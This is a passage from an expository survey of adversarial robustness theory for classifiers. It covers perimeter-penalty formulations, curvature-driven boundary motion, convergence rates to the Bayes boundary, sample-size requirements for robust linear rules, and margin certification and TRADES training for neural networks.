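Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B)

Standard risk satisfies the same relation with equality, so if A and B are both optimal, their union and intersection are optimal too. Under mild conditions, this implies that there is a largest and a smallest optimal +1 region.

### An exact convex relaxation

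Searching over regions is hard because a region cannot change by degrees. Bungert and colleagues replace it with a function u(x) between 0 and 1. A negative example at x costs u(x), a positive one costs 1 − u(x), and the penalty becomes

ε TV_ε(u) = ∫ (highest u within ε of x − u(x)) p₋(x) dx + ∫ (u(x) − lowest u within ε of x) p₊(x) dx

This is a version of total variation, a measure of how much a function rises and falls that is common in image processing. The new problem is convex. Its minimum equals the lowest robust risk because the objective value of any u is the average, over thresholds t between 0 and 1, of the robust risk of the rule that outputs +1 where u(x) ≥ t. This average cannot be lower than the risk of the best rule, and if u is optimal, almost every threshold must give an optimal rule. We can also interpret u(x) as the probability that a randomised classifier outputs +1,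 which also explains why randomising does not help when every rule is available.

The qualifier "almost every" matters because a fixed threshold can give a bad rule. In the earlier example of two identical classes, let u be 0.49 at the point 0 and 0.5 elsewhere. Its objective value is 0.505, close to the minimum of 0.5. Thresholds between 0.49 and 0.5, including 0.5 itself, give a rule with a robust risk of 1, while all others give a constant rule with a risk of 1/2. The relaxation also does not reduce the size of the problem, since u is a function on the whole input space.

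### Very small budgets

For continuous densities, as ε tends to zero, Per_ε(A) approaches the length of the boundary (surface area in more than two dimensions) weighted by the total input density, ρ = p₊ + p₋. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove this in a sense strong enough to show how the optimal robust classifiers behave. When several Bayes classifiers exist, the optimal robust classifiers approach one with the smallest weighted boundary, provided that this boundary is regular enough. In the square, this boundary is a straight vertical line. If inputs were sparser in one part of the coin-flip region, the boundary would tend to run through that part.

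Bungert and Stinson also allow discontinuous densities, for which the selection rule can be misleading. In one of their examples, negatives have density 3/16 between −2 and −1, positives have density 5/16 between 1 and 2, and both have density 2/16 between −1 and 1. Every boundary from −1 to 1, with +1 predicted to its right, gives the minimum standard risk of 1/4. The limiting penalty is 3/16 at −1 and 4/16 at the other boundaries, so they conclude that −1 is the preferred boundary.

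A direct calculation gives a different answer. At a budget of 0.1, the robust risk is 28.1% with the boundary at −1 and 27.5% with the boundary anywhere from −0.9 to 0.9, which is the lowest any rule can reach. The limiting penalty is low at −1 because moving the boundary slightly to the left reduces Per_ε. But that move also increases the standard risk in proportion to ε, and by more than it reduces Per_ε.

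The weight on the penalty and the width of the strip don't both have to equal ε. With a weight of α, the objective becomes

(α/ε) × robust risk + (1 − α/ε) × standard risk

For example, at a budget of 0.1, a weight of 0.025 gives a mixture of one quarter robust risk and three quarters standard risk. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method also lets the designer set the weight separately from the budget.

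### How curvature moves the boundary

On a line, an optimal boundary point balances the positive density on one side against the negative density on the other. In higher dimensions the balance also depends on how the boundary bends. Let ν be the unit vector that points out of the +1 region at a boundary point x, and let κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} be the principal curvatures, which measure the bending in each direction. They are positive where the +1 region bulges outwards, and each equals 1/r on a sphere of radius r. For an ℓ2 budget and a smooth boundary, García Trillos and Murray derive the condition

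p₊(x − εν) × ∏(1 − εκᵢ) = p₋(x + εν) × ∏(1 + εκᵢ)

The products account for differences in surface area. Around a round +1 region, the surface at distance ε outside the boundary is larger than the one at distance ε inside it. When the boundary moves outward, the area where negatives become exposed is therefore larger than the area where positives become protected, so the best region is smaller than it would be if only the densities mattered.

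Differentiating the condition at ε = 0 gives the speed v at which the boundary first moves outwards as the budget grows:

v = −( ρ Σκᵢ + ∇ρ·ν ) / ( (∇p₋ − ∇p₊)·ν )

The published formula has the opposite sign in the denominator, which contradicts the paper's derivation. The first term in the numerator shortens the boundary by pulling in bulges and filling dents. The second term moves the boundary towards regions with fewer inputs, as it does in one dimension. The denominator measures how sharply the classes separate at the boundary. If it is large, even a small move causes many errors on unperturbed inputs, so the boundary moves slowly.

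For Gaussian classes with equal variances, the Bayes boundary is flat, so only the density term remains. In the earlier example with means ±1 and a positive share of one fifth, this term moves the threshold towards the minority class by 0.69 times the budget when the budget is small.

García Trillos and Murray isolate the curvature term with inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. At distance s from the centre, the label is −1 with probability s, so the Bayes classifier outputs +1 within a radius of 1/2. In two dimensions, solving the condition exactly gives an optimal radius of

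r = ( 1 + √(1 − 8ε − 16ε²) ) / 4

among discs around the centre, as long as a disc beats the constant rules.

| ℓ2 budget | Best radius | Standard risk | Robust risk | Robust risk of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.437 | 25.4% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.377 | 26.3% | 32.6% | 33.6% |

Always outputting −1 has a robust risk of 33.3%, which is lower than that of any disc once the budget reaches about 0.089. The best disc's radius is still about 0.35 at that point, so the +1 region disappears abruptly instead of shrinking gradually to zero. In d dimensions, the radius initially shrinks d − 1 times as fast as the budget grows, because a sphere in more dimensions curves in more directions.

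The boundary initially moves at the same speed as it would when minimising standard risk plus ε times the weighted boundary length. For slightly larger budgets, García Trillos and Murray prove that the moving boundary stays globally optimal if the full equation has a smooth solution and the classes separate at a positive rate all along the Bayes boundary. They don't prove that such a solution exists. Smooth densities alone don't guarantee the separation condition. If two positive-class Gaussians sit at opposite corners of a square and two negative-class ones at the other corners, the Bayes boundary is a pair of lines that cross in the middle, where the separation rate is zero.

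Without the denominator, the motion would be a weighted form of mean curvature flow, in which a surface moves to reduce its area. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, obtain that flow from a modified training scheme. The scheme starts from the Bayes classifier and retrains repeatedly, each time using the previous rule's outputs as labels. Points far from the previous boundary get more weight, so the boundary can move only a little per round. As ε shrinks and the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε, the boundary follows the flow for as long as the flow stays smooth. This result only indirectly supports the idea that adversarial training works by shortening the boundary, because ordinary adversarial training keeps the original labels and does not use these weights.

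### How far the robust boundary can be from the Bayes boundary

The motion equation requires smoothness that nobody has proved in general. Another line of work bounds the total displacement directly, using the Hausdorff distance between the +1 regions of the optimal robust classifier and the Bayes classifier. This measure of geometric accuracy is the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

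Standard accuracy depends on how often a rule misclassifies inputs, whereas geometric accuracy depends on where the rule differs from the Bayes classifier. A long, thin spike in the decision boundary through a nearly empty part of the input space barely lowers standard accuracy but makes the Hausdorff distance large. In the disc example, a budget of 0.05 moves the boundary by an eighth of its radius but raises the standard risk by only 0.4 percentage points.

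Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, proved that this distance tends to zero as the budget does. Earlier results had controlled only the volume on which the two rules disagree, which allows thin spikes. Morris and Murray's proof also covers some weaker adversaries, such as one that perturbs inputs at random and succeeds only if a large enough share of the perturbations changes the output. Under additional assumptions, the distance is at most of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the dimension.

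In 2026, Morris and colleagues improved the older rate to order √ε when the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps, and to order ε when it is smooth. Neither exponent depends on the dimension. Ignoring constants, a budget of ε = 0.0001 gives 0.01 for a Lipschitz boundary and 0.0001 for a smooth one, while the older rate gives 0.1 in two dimensions and 0.91 in 98.

The theorem applies to any norm and allows every decision rule. Its assumptions concern the data:

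- Both densities are continuous, change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary, and are never both zero.
- The gap between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, which also makes the Bayes classifier unique.
- For the faster rate, the boundary is smooth in a sense that fits the adversary's norm. With an ℓ2 budget its direction must change at a bounded rate, while with an ℓ∞ budget even some shapes with corners qualify, such as a square aligned with the axes.

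The bound holds within any bounded region of the input space, with a constant that depends on the region. The crossing lines in the four-Gaussian example violate the second assumption because the difference between the densities flattens out where the lines meet.

### The barrier argument

The proof shows that a rule whose +1 region extends too far beyond the Bayes region cannot be optimal. Suppose the farthest point of the +1 region, excluding a margin of ε at its edge, lies a distance D outside the Bayes region. The density of negatives there exceeds that of positives by at least a constant times D. Relabelling a ball of radius r + ε as −1 makes negatives within r of its centre safe, but may turn positives within r + 2ε of the centre into errors. The ball of radius r + 2ε has (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the volume of the ball of radius r, a relative excess of about 2dε/r when ε is small. Relabelling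 therefore lowers the robust risk whenever D is larger than a constant times dε/r.

The last step is to choose the radius r. Near a corner, a ball that avoids the Bayes region can only have a radius of about D. The condition becomes D² > constant × dε, so an optimal rule cannot extend farther than order √ε. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits against the farthest point from outside, so D cannot exceed order ε. Swapping the labels gives the same limits for the −1 region.

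Near a corner, the optimal boundary can move much farther than the budget ε. Morris and colleagues consider a right-angled corner near which the gap between the densities equals the distance to the boundary, and they approximate the adversary's effect by ε times the boundary length. Rounding the corner with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by 0.43r, which reduces this effect by 0.43rε. It also misclassifies a patch whose area is of order r² and whose density gap is of order r, which adds error of order r³. The two changes balance when r is of order √ε. With the constants included, the tip of the corner retreats by about 1.1√ε. For a budget of 0.0001, that is 0.011, more than a hundred times the budget.

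For smooth boundaries, the constant in the bound typically grows in proportion to d. The shrinking ball is one example, since its radius falls d − 1 times as fast as the budget grows.

### Learning the boundary from a sample

Morris and colleagues extend both rates to the rule that minimises robust risk on n random examples. This rule labels only the sampled points, and the adversary can move an input only to another sampled point. They assume that the data fill a bounded region and that both labels can occur everywhere in it, which excludes noise-free classes.

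In three or more dimensions, the √ε rate requires a sample of order ε^(−3d/2), up to logarithmic factors, and the ε rate requires slightly more than ε^(−2d). Ignoring constants, at a budget of 0.1 these are about 32,000 and a million examples in three dimensions, and 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ in ten. Morris and colleagues expect about ε^(−d) to be enough for smooth boundaries, because that many examples put one in nearly every ball of radius ε. They attribute the larger requirements to their method of proof. Even ε^(−d) is far more examples than anyone could collect for images with thousands of pixels. Morris and colleagues credit ChatGPT with the first proof of the lemma that extended the sample result to norms with corners, such as ℓ∞.

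### Whether richer classes remove the trade-off

Nakkiran argued that robustness conflicts with accuracy because the available rules are too simple. Morris and colleagues present their theorem as the complement of that argument. They show that when every rule is allowed, robust classifiers lose only a small, quantified amount of geometric accuracy. For smooth Bayes boundaries, the loss of standard accuracy is even smaller. The robust and Bayes rules disagree only in a strip of width order ε, where the densities differ by at most order ε, so the standard risk rises by order ε² within any bounded region. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found the same order for equally common Gaussian classes.

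The Gaussian results show that when the classes differ in size, no rule, however complex, minimises both the standard and the robust risk at any positive budget. The loss can be tiny, though. In the example where one fifth of cases are positive, a budget of 0.05 raises the standard risk by only about 0.01 percentage points.

The bound also gives little information when the dimension is high. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features of mean 0.01, a linear rule is optimal among all rules for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and using it lowers standard accuracy by 8 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's constant can grow with the dimension, but a numerically small budget need not be small in the theorem's sense.

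Nakkiran's explanation therefore holds for some distributions, such as the one where rounding each coordinate restores full accuracy under attack, but not for others. The 2026 theorem shows that the unavoidable displacement vanishes as the budget shrinks, provided the distribution is fixed and meets the theorem's conditions. Attacks on image classifiers have a fixed budget in thousands of dimensions, and there the theorem cannot show how much of the lost accuracy is due to the data and how much is due to the hypothesis class.

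## Learning a robust linear rule from limited data, 2018 to 2026

Finding an optimal robust classifier requires full knowledge of the data distribution. A learner has only n labelled examples, so its robust risk is the lowest robust risk any rule can reach plus an excess from estimating the rule from too few examples. An adversary can increase both. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that the excess can be large even when the lowest possible robust risk is close to zero.

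They had noticed the same gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues later reported. A network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 fitted its training images almost perfectly under ℓ∞ attack, but classified only 47% of test images correctly under the same attack. Its standard test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to generalise. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with little difference between training and test images.

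### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues analysed two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, where ‖μ‖2 = √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has size 1. Each input coordinate has noise with standard deviation σ, which may be as large as order d^(1/4). The learner does not know μ. A simple method is to use the average of y_i x_i over the training examples as the weights w.

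This method needs only one example to bring its standard risk below 1%. One example is also enough to bring its robust risk below 1% for ℓ∞ budgets ε up to ¼d^(−1/4). For larger budgets, up to ε = ¼, reaching the same robust risk takes on the order of ε²√d examples.

The gap arises because noise in the weights affects the two risks differently. When the rule scores an ordinary input, the signal adds up over d coordinates while the noise mostly cancels. An adversary lowers the score by ε‖w‖1, and the noise increases ‖w‖1 without cancelling.

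Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6, the budget is 0.25, and each coordinate of μ comes from a standard normal distribution. If μ were known, some rule would have almost no standard or robust error, so nearly all the errors below come from limited data.

| Training examples | Averaging rule, standard risk | Averaging rule, robust risk | Lowest robust risk of any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 72% | 28% |
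| 2 | under 0.01% | 31% | 9% |
| 3 | under 0.01% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm. When n is much smaller than σ², the learner's best estimate of a coordinate of μ typically has size √n/σ, and the largest of the d estimates is about √(2 ln d) times that. If the largest is below ε, the adversary can subtract the whole estimated mean from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The learner then has no information that separates the classes, so its expected robust risk is close to 1/2. With σ² of order √d, this happens whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d.

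That bound is a factor of log d below the number of examples known to be enough. Bhagoji and colleagues closed the gap in 2019 by deriving the exact minimum, which gives the last column of the table. Their calculation includes attacks that leave part of the estimated mean in place, but too little to distinguish from the noise. The best learner shrinks the sample average towards zero, then soft-thresholds the result by ε, as the optimal rule does with a known mean. With a single example in the case above, it gives 87% of the coordinates zero weight.

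The extra data requirement depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model like Nakkiran's rounding example, but in theirs the learner must learn which value each coordinate tends to take in each class. Linear rules again need many more examples under attack, but a rule that rounds the coordinates first needs only one example. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, adding a thresholding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness known in 2018 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1.

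Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, measured the excess risk directly, for any covariance and any norm. They summarise a problem's difficulty by r, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which is twice the quantity α from the theory of optimal Gaussian rules, so the lowest robust risk is Φ(−r/2). Among problems with the same r, the smallest excess that a learner can guarantee is of order

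e^(−r²/8) × d/n

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The budget enters only through r. If the variances are 1 and ‖μ‖2 = 3, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lowers r from 6 to 4. The lowest risk rises from 0.13% to 2.3%, and the excess grows by a factor of about e^2.5, or 12, so the learner needs roughly 12 times as many examples to keep the excess the same.

The method that reaches this rate estimates the mean and covariance from the sample and puts them into the formula for the optimal robust weights. Its risk approaches the minimum as n grows, while the averaging rule's risk generally does not, because that rule's weights approach μ regardless of the perturbation budget.

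### Reducing adversarial training to a few numbers

Dan and colleagues analyse a rule built for Gaussian data, whereas practitioners train by minimising a worst-case loss. Two groups worked out what this training produces when n and d grow with the ratio n/d fixed, a limit in which the estimation error does not vanish.

With unit variances and independent coordinates, the two risks of a linear rule depend on only three numbers: w·μ, ‖w‖2 and the dual norm ‖w‖∗. In the limit, each of them settles at a fixed value. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, and Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, find these values in three steps:

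1. They replace the search over perturbations with the dual-norm term ε‖w‖∗.
2. They apply the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which swaps a problem containing an n-by-d random matrix for one containing only random vectors, with the same limiting solution.
3. They optimise over the direction of w, which leaves a handful of scalar unknowns. Taheri and colleagues need eight for ℓ∞ training.

The predictions closely matched simulations with only 200 to 400 dimensions.

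For ℓ2 budgets the result is easy to interpret. If c is the cosine of the angle between w and μ, then

standard risk = Φ(−c‖μ‖2) and robust risk = Φ(−(c‖μ‖2 − ε))

Limited data can therefore do harm only by lowering c.

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also found a sharp threshold for n/d. Below it, some linear rule almost certainly separates the training data with a margin above ε. Above it, almost certainly none does. For ℓ2 budgets their formula is equivalent to

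threshold = max over c of (1 − c²) / E[ (g + ε − c‖μ‖2)+² ]

where g is a standard normal variable. When ‖μ‖2 = 1, the threshold is 3.7 examples per dimension without an adversary, 2.3 at a budget of 0.25 and 1.5 at a budget of 0.5.

Below the threshold, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget converges to the ordinary maximum-margin rule, so the budget has no effect on standard accuracy. This rule can be a poor choice when data are scarce, for example when ‖μ‖2 = 1, there are two examples per dimension and the budget is 0.3.

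| Rule | Cosine c | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule, known mean | 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Average of the y_i x_i | 0.82 | 20.7% | 30.3% |
| Adversarial training (maximum margin) | 0.58 | 28.2% | 39.1% |

The attack alone raises the optimal rule's error by 8.3 percentage points. Estimating the mean by averaging adds 6.1 points, and using the maximum-margin rule instead of averaging adds another 8.8.

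### Which budget to train with

In this example, the largest margin any linear rule attains is about 0.33. If the training budget is larger than this, no linear rule separates the data by the required margin, and the weights stay finite. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that ℓ2 adversarial training in this regime improves standard accuracy at every sample ratio they tried.

This is probably because a larger budget shrinks the weight vector w, which moves all the scores towards zero, where the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Every example then has almost the same influence, and the direction of w approaches the average of the y_i x_i. The weights reach zero at a budget of about 1.2. Just before that, the cosine is close to 0.82, the value for the averaging rule, and well above the 0.58 of the maximum-margin rule.

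The best training budget can therefore differ from the test budget. Taheri and colleagues point out that, with ℓ2 attacks and equal variances, robust risk is lowest when w is best aligned with μ. The same training budget is then best for every test budget, and it also minimises standard risk.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the test budget does matter. Taheri and colleagues trained with the hinge loss and tested at budgets of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d. The best training budget was typically larger than the test budget and shrank as n/d grew. A designer with little data may therefore benefit from training against a stronger adversary than the one expected, and can choose the training budget by measuring robust accuracy on held-out data.

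ℓ∞ adversarial training can raise or lower standard accuracy, depending on the budget and the amount of data. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found that it lowers standard accuracy as long as the data are robustly separable. Once the budget is too large for robust separability, increasing it further first improves standard accuracy and then reduces it, with a turning point that depends on n/d. Taheri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training had almost no effect on standard accuracy when examples were very scarce, improved it at moderate n/d, and reduced it when data were plentiful.

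A simple explanation fits these results. With moderate data, adversarial training helps by reducing the influence of noise in the sample. When data is abundant, little noise remains, so the training only shifts the weights towards the robust optimum, which lowers standard accuracy. This explanation also fits the reversal that Tsipras and colleagues saw on MNIST.

In both groups' experiments, more data always reduced standard risk for a fixed budget. Neither group saw double descent, a pattern in which test error rises and then falls again as the number of weights grows relative to the number of examples.

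### Directions that cost nothing to defend

Tanner and colleagues asked which features cause the trade-off. In their model, inputs come from one Gaussian distribution centred at zero, and the label is the sign of w₀·x/√d plus noise of variance τ², where w₀ is a fixed vector of true weights. The coordinates fall into blocks, and this block feature model gives each block four parameters:

- the variance of its inputs
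- the typical size of its true weights, which sets how much the block matters for the label
- how far the adversary can move inputs within it
- how strongly adversarial training defends it

The usefulness of the features measures how well the true score predicts the label, and their robustness measures the same thing after the worst allowed perturbation:

usefulness = E[ y w₀·x ] / √d

robustness = E[ min over allowed δ of y w₀·(x + δ) ] / √d

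Both definitions also apply to a single block. A block can be useful but not robust if its inputs vary little compared with the distance the adversary can move them.

For a learned rule w, the standard risk in the high-dimensional limit is

standard risk = (1/π) arccos( m / √((ρ + τ²)q) )

The quantity m = w₀·Σw/d measures how well the learned weights w align with the true weights w₀, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs. The quantities ρ = w₀·Σw₀/d and q = w·Σw/d measure the sizes of the true and learned weights, also weighted by Σ. The numbers P and A measure how far the training perturbation and the real attack, respectively, can shift the learned score. Boundary risk depends on both A/q and the alignment.

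Without label noise, the standard risk is the angle between the two weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. An alignment of m/√(ρq) = 0.9 gives a standard risk of 14.4%. With label noise of τ² = ρ/10 and the same alignment, the risk rises to 17.2%. Even perfect alignment would leave a risk of 9.7%, which more data cannot reduce.

Tanner and colleagues prove that if all the features belong to one block, the effect of adversarial training on both risks shrinks at least as fast as d/n, whatever the training budget. The choice of defence therefore matters in large samples only if the features differ from each other. With two equally useful blocks, stronger protection of the less robust block lowered boundary risk but raised standard risk, and the sum of the two risks did not always fall. Defending all directions equally worked well, because the same perturbation affects the less robust block more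 than the robust one.

Training can make a classifier robust to perturbations in some directions without reducing its accuracy. Suppose the label is the sign of the first of two independent coordinates with unit variance, and a learner with few examples finds the weights (1, 0.5). Its standard risk is 14.8%. If the adversary can move only the second coordinate, training with a large enough perturbation budget in that direction reduces the second weight to zero. The adversary then can't change any prediction, and the standard risk falls to zero.

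Tanner and colleagues found that when attacks were concentrated on directions perpendicular to w₀, the boundary risk fell to zero as the training budget grew. When attacks were concentrated along w₀, defending against them also weakened the signal the classifier needs. Robust risk was then lowest at one intermediate training budget, which a designer has to find by tuning.

### When more data or adversarial training hurts

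Limited data can create a trade-off between standard and robust risk even when the distribution has none. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi cite an example by Raghunathan and colleagues in which one rule minimises both risks, yet a trade-off appears in finite samples. The same can happen with Gaussian classes. Suppose they have 10,000 independent features with mean 0.02y and unit variance, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.01. Equal weights minimise both risks, but someone fitting a rule to 1,000 examples does not know that the means are equal.

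| Rule | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (known mean) | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Sample average | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| Sample average, soft-thresholded by 0.01 | 15.2% | 37.5% |

Thresholding removes features whose sample means happen to be close to zero, which reduces what the adversary can exploit but also discards useful information. This trade-off disappears as the sample grows, because the learner eventually finds the equal weights.

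More data can also reduce standard accuracy. According to Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, Min and colleagues studied Gaussian classes with a linear loss and found that the effect of more data depends on the adversary's strength. Accuracy can fall in this way with the same 10,000 features, for example, if the budget rises to 0.03, above the mean of every feature.

| Training examples | Standard risk, average soft-thresholded by 0.03 | Robust risk |
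|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 62% |
| 40,000 | 41% | 54% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% |

The adversary can erase every feature, so no rule has a robust risk below 50%. With few examples, many sample means exceed 0.03 by chance, usually with the right sign, and the learner keeps those features. With more examples, it learns that none can withstand the attack and drops them. Standard accuracy falls here because the optimal rule changes, and a small sample only delays the drop.

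Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) study how adversarial training can even reduce robust accuracy. This can happen in a small example where the first coordinate is 6y and another 1,000 coordinates contain standard normal noise unrelated to the label. The adversary can move only the first coordinate, by up to 3, so a rule that uses the sign of that coordinate makes no errors even under attack.

A learner with 20 examples can separate the classes using the noise as well as the signal. In the maximum-margin rule, the ratio of the weight on the useful first coordinate to the length of the vector of remaining weights is about s√(20/1,000), where s is the size of the signal in the training data. In ordinary training, s is 6. Adversarial training moves each example by 3 towards the other class, which reduces s to 3 and halves this ratio.

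| Training method | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | under 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.5% | 10% |

Adversarial training weakens the first coordinate, the only informative feature, but leaves the noise unchanged. More examples would reduce the harm because the relative weight on the first coordinate grows with the square root of n.

### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

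An adversary can exploit weights that any accurate rule needs and weights that are present only because of estimation error. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, isolate the effect of estimation error. They call an attack consistent if it changes the learned rule's output but leaves the true score w₀·x unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w₀.

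For a learned rule w without a constant term, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

|w·x| ≤ ε × min over ν of ‖w − νw₀‖∗

An unrestricted adversary needs only |w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖∗ to succeed. The consistent adversary can't use any part of w proportional to w₀, so the formula subtracts from w the multiple of w₀ that leaves the smallest dual norm. For an ℓ2 budget, this leaves the part of w perpendicular to w₀.

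If the labels contain no noise and the inputs are Gaussian, a consistent attack with budget ε causes the same robust risk as an unrestricted attack with a smaller budget. Under ℓ2, the smaller budget is ε times the sine of the angle between the learned direction w and the true direction w₀. If the cosine of that angle is 0.9, a consistent attack with a budget of 1 causes the same robust risk as an unrestricted attack with a budget of 0.44. If the learner recovers the true direction perfectly, consistent attacks cause no robust risk, but unrestricted attacks still can.

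More data should therefore help particularly against consistent attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the robust risk from these attacks falls faster with n/d than ordinary robust risk does. In their setting, it does not reach zero at any fixed n/d, because even the best learner's weights remain slightly misaligned. Regularising with the dual of the attack's norm can reduce the vulnerable part of w.

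Under their definition, a consistent attack must preserve the true score, which is stricter than preserving the label. In the example with 1,000 noise coordinates, the attack moves the first coordinate from 6 to 3, which preserves the label but changes the true score, so the attack is not consistent. The consistent robust risk is therefore a lower bound on the risk from label-preserving attacks, and ordinary robust risk is an upper bound.

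The analysis also shows that the budget must shrink as the dimension grows for the problem to remain meaningful. Vilucchio and colleagues give each input coordinate a variance of 1/d, so a typical input has length 1. Under an ℓ2 budget, the probability that a consistent attack exists is 2Φ(ε√d s) − 1, where s is the sine of the angle between w and w₀. If the cosine of that angle is 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, this probability is 22% in 10 dimensions, 61% in 100 and 99% in 1,000.

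To keep the probability away from 0 and 1 as d grows, an ℓ2 budget has to shrink like 1/√d and an ℓ∞ budget like 1/d. If the coordinates have unit variance instead, both budgets are √d times larger, so the ℓ2 budget stays constant and the ℓ∞ budget shrinks like 1/√d. Taheri and colleagues use this scaling for their ℓ∞ budgets. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the ℓ∞ budget can stay constant because the length of the class means grows like √d, so the signal in each coordinate stays about the same size as d grows.

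## Margins and robust training in neural networks, 2018 to 2026

For a linear rule, dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the exact distance to the decision boundary, because the score changes at the same rate everywhere. A neural network's score changes at different rates in different places, and its boundary can bend. The margin of a correctly classified input x is then the solution of a search over perturbations:

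minimise ‖δ‖ subject to y f(x + δ) ≤ 0

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, call the solution the shortest successful perturbation and note that finding it is generally intractable. Researchers instead use either a quick estimate based on the slope of the score at x or a guaranteed lower bound.

### Estimating and certifying the margin

The estimate treats f near x as a linear function with the same value and slope. If ∇f(x) is the gradient, the vector of slopes in each coordinate, the linear formula gives

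margin ≈ |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖∗

Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose boundary is a circle of radius 1, and an ℓ2 adversary.

| Point | Score | Length of gradient | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | −0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0) | −0.99 | 0.2 | 4.95 | 0.9 |

The estimate can be too low or too high, so it cannot show that an input is safe. The score is almost flat near the centre of the circle, so the estimate there is more than five times the true distance. Ding and colleagues observe that training methods based on such local estimates had not produced strong robustness.

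The lower bound requires a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. A perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/L then cannot bring the score to zero, so

margin ≥ |f(x)| / L

The gradient's norm is at most 1.82 everywhere within a distance of 0.41 from the point (0.5, 0). With L = 1.82, the bound is 0.75/1.82 = 0.41, somewhat below the true distance of 0.5.

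Multiplying the norms of a network's weight matrices is a simple way to get an L that holds everywhere, but the product can be far too large. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x) always outputs x, so its true L is 1. Each of its two layers has norm √2, so the product is 2 and the guaranteed margin at x = 1 is half the true one. A stack of ten copies still computes x, but the product rises to 1,024 and the guaranteed margin at x = 1 falls to about 0.001.

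In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous. Designers can instead build networks whose L is at most 1 by construction, but this lowers standard accuracy. Another option is randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input and certifies an ℓ2 radius for the result. It needs hundreds or thousands of network evaluations per input.

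Their own method detects attacks and leaves the classifier unchanged. If a perturbation of size at most ε carries an input across the boundary, the score at the new point is at most Lε in absolute value. Refusing every input with a score that small therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. For ordinary networks, they replace L with a local estimate, and the guarantee then covers only some inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack tested, with a formal certificate for 62% to 82% of them. But at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of the detectors also refused 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training of the classifier reduced that figure to 32.2% because it moved the clean images farther from the boundary.

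### TRADES: a penalty on boundary risk

TRADES, the 2019 method of Zhang and colleagues, uses neither substitute. It penalises a network when a perturbation changes its output, whether or not the original output was correct. Let φ be a surrogate loss that is consistent without an adversary, with φ(0) at least 1, and let the excess loss be the expected ordinary loss minus its minimum. Then for every λ > 0,

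robust risk − lowest standard risk ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess loss) + E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x + δ)/λ ) ]

The function ψ depends on the loss, and for the hinge loss ψ(t) = t. The first term on the right bounds how far the standard risk exceeds its minimum, and the second bounds the boundary risk. If some perturbation δ flips the output at x, then f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, and the loss at their product is at least φ(0), so each such input adds at least 1 to the average.

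Zhang and colleagues proved that no bound of this form can be tighter for every distribution. They also tested the bound on a network that distinguishes 1s from 3s in MNIST, where its two sides differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. However, the robust risk was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the true value.

For training, they move the weight 1/λ outside the loss and minimise

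loss( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) × max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Each update has three steps:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each training input. Without it, the two outputs in the penalty would be equal and the gradient would be zero.
2. Move the copy repeatedly in the direction that makes its output differ most from the original output. After each move, bring it back within ε of the original.
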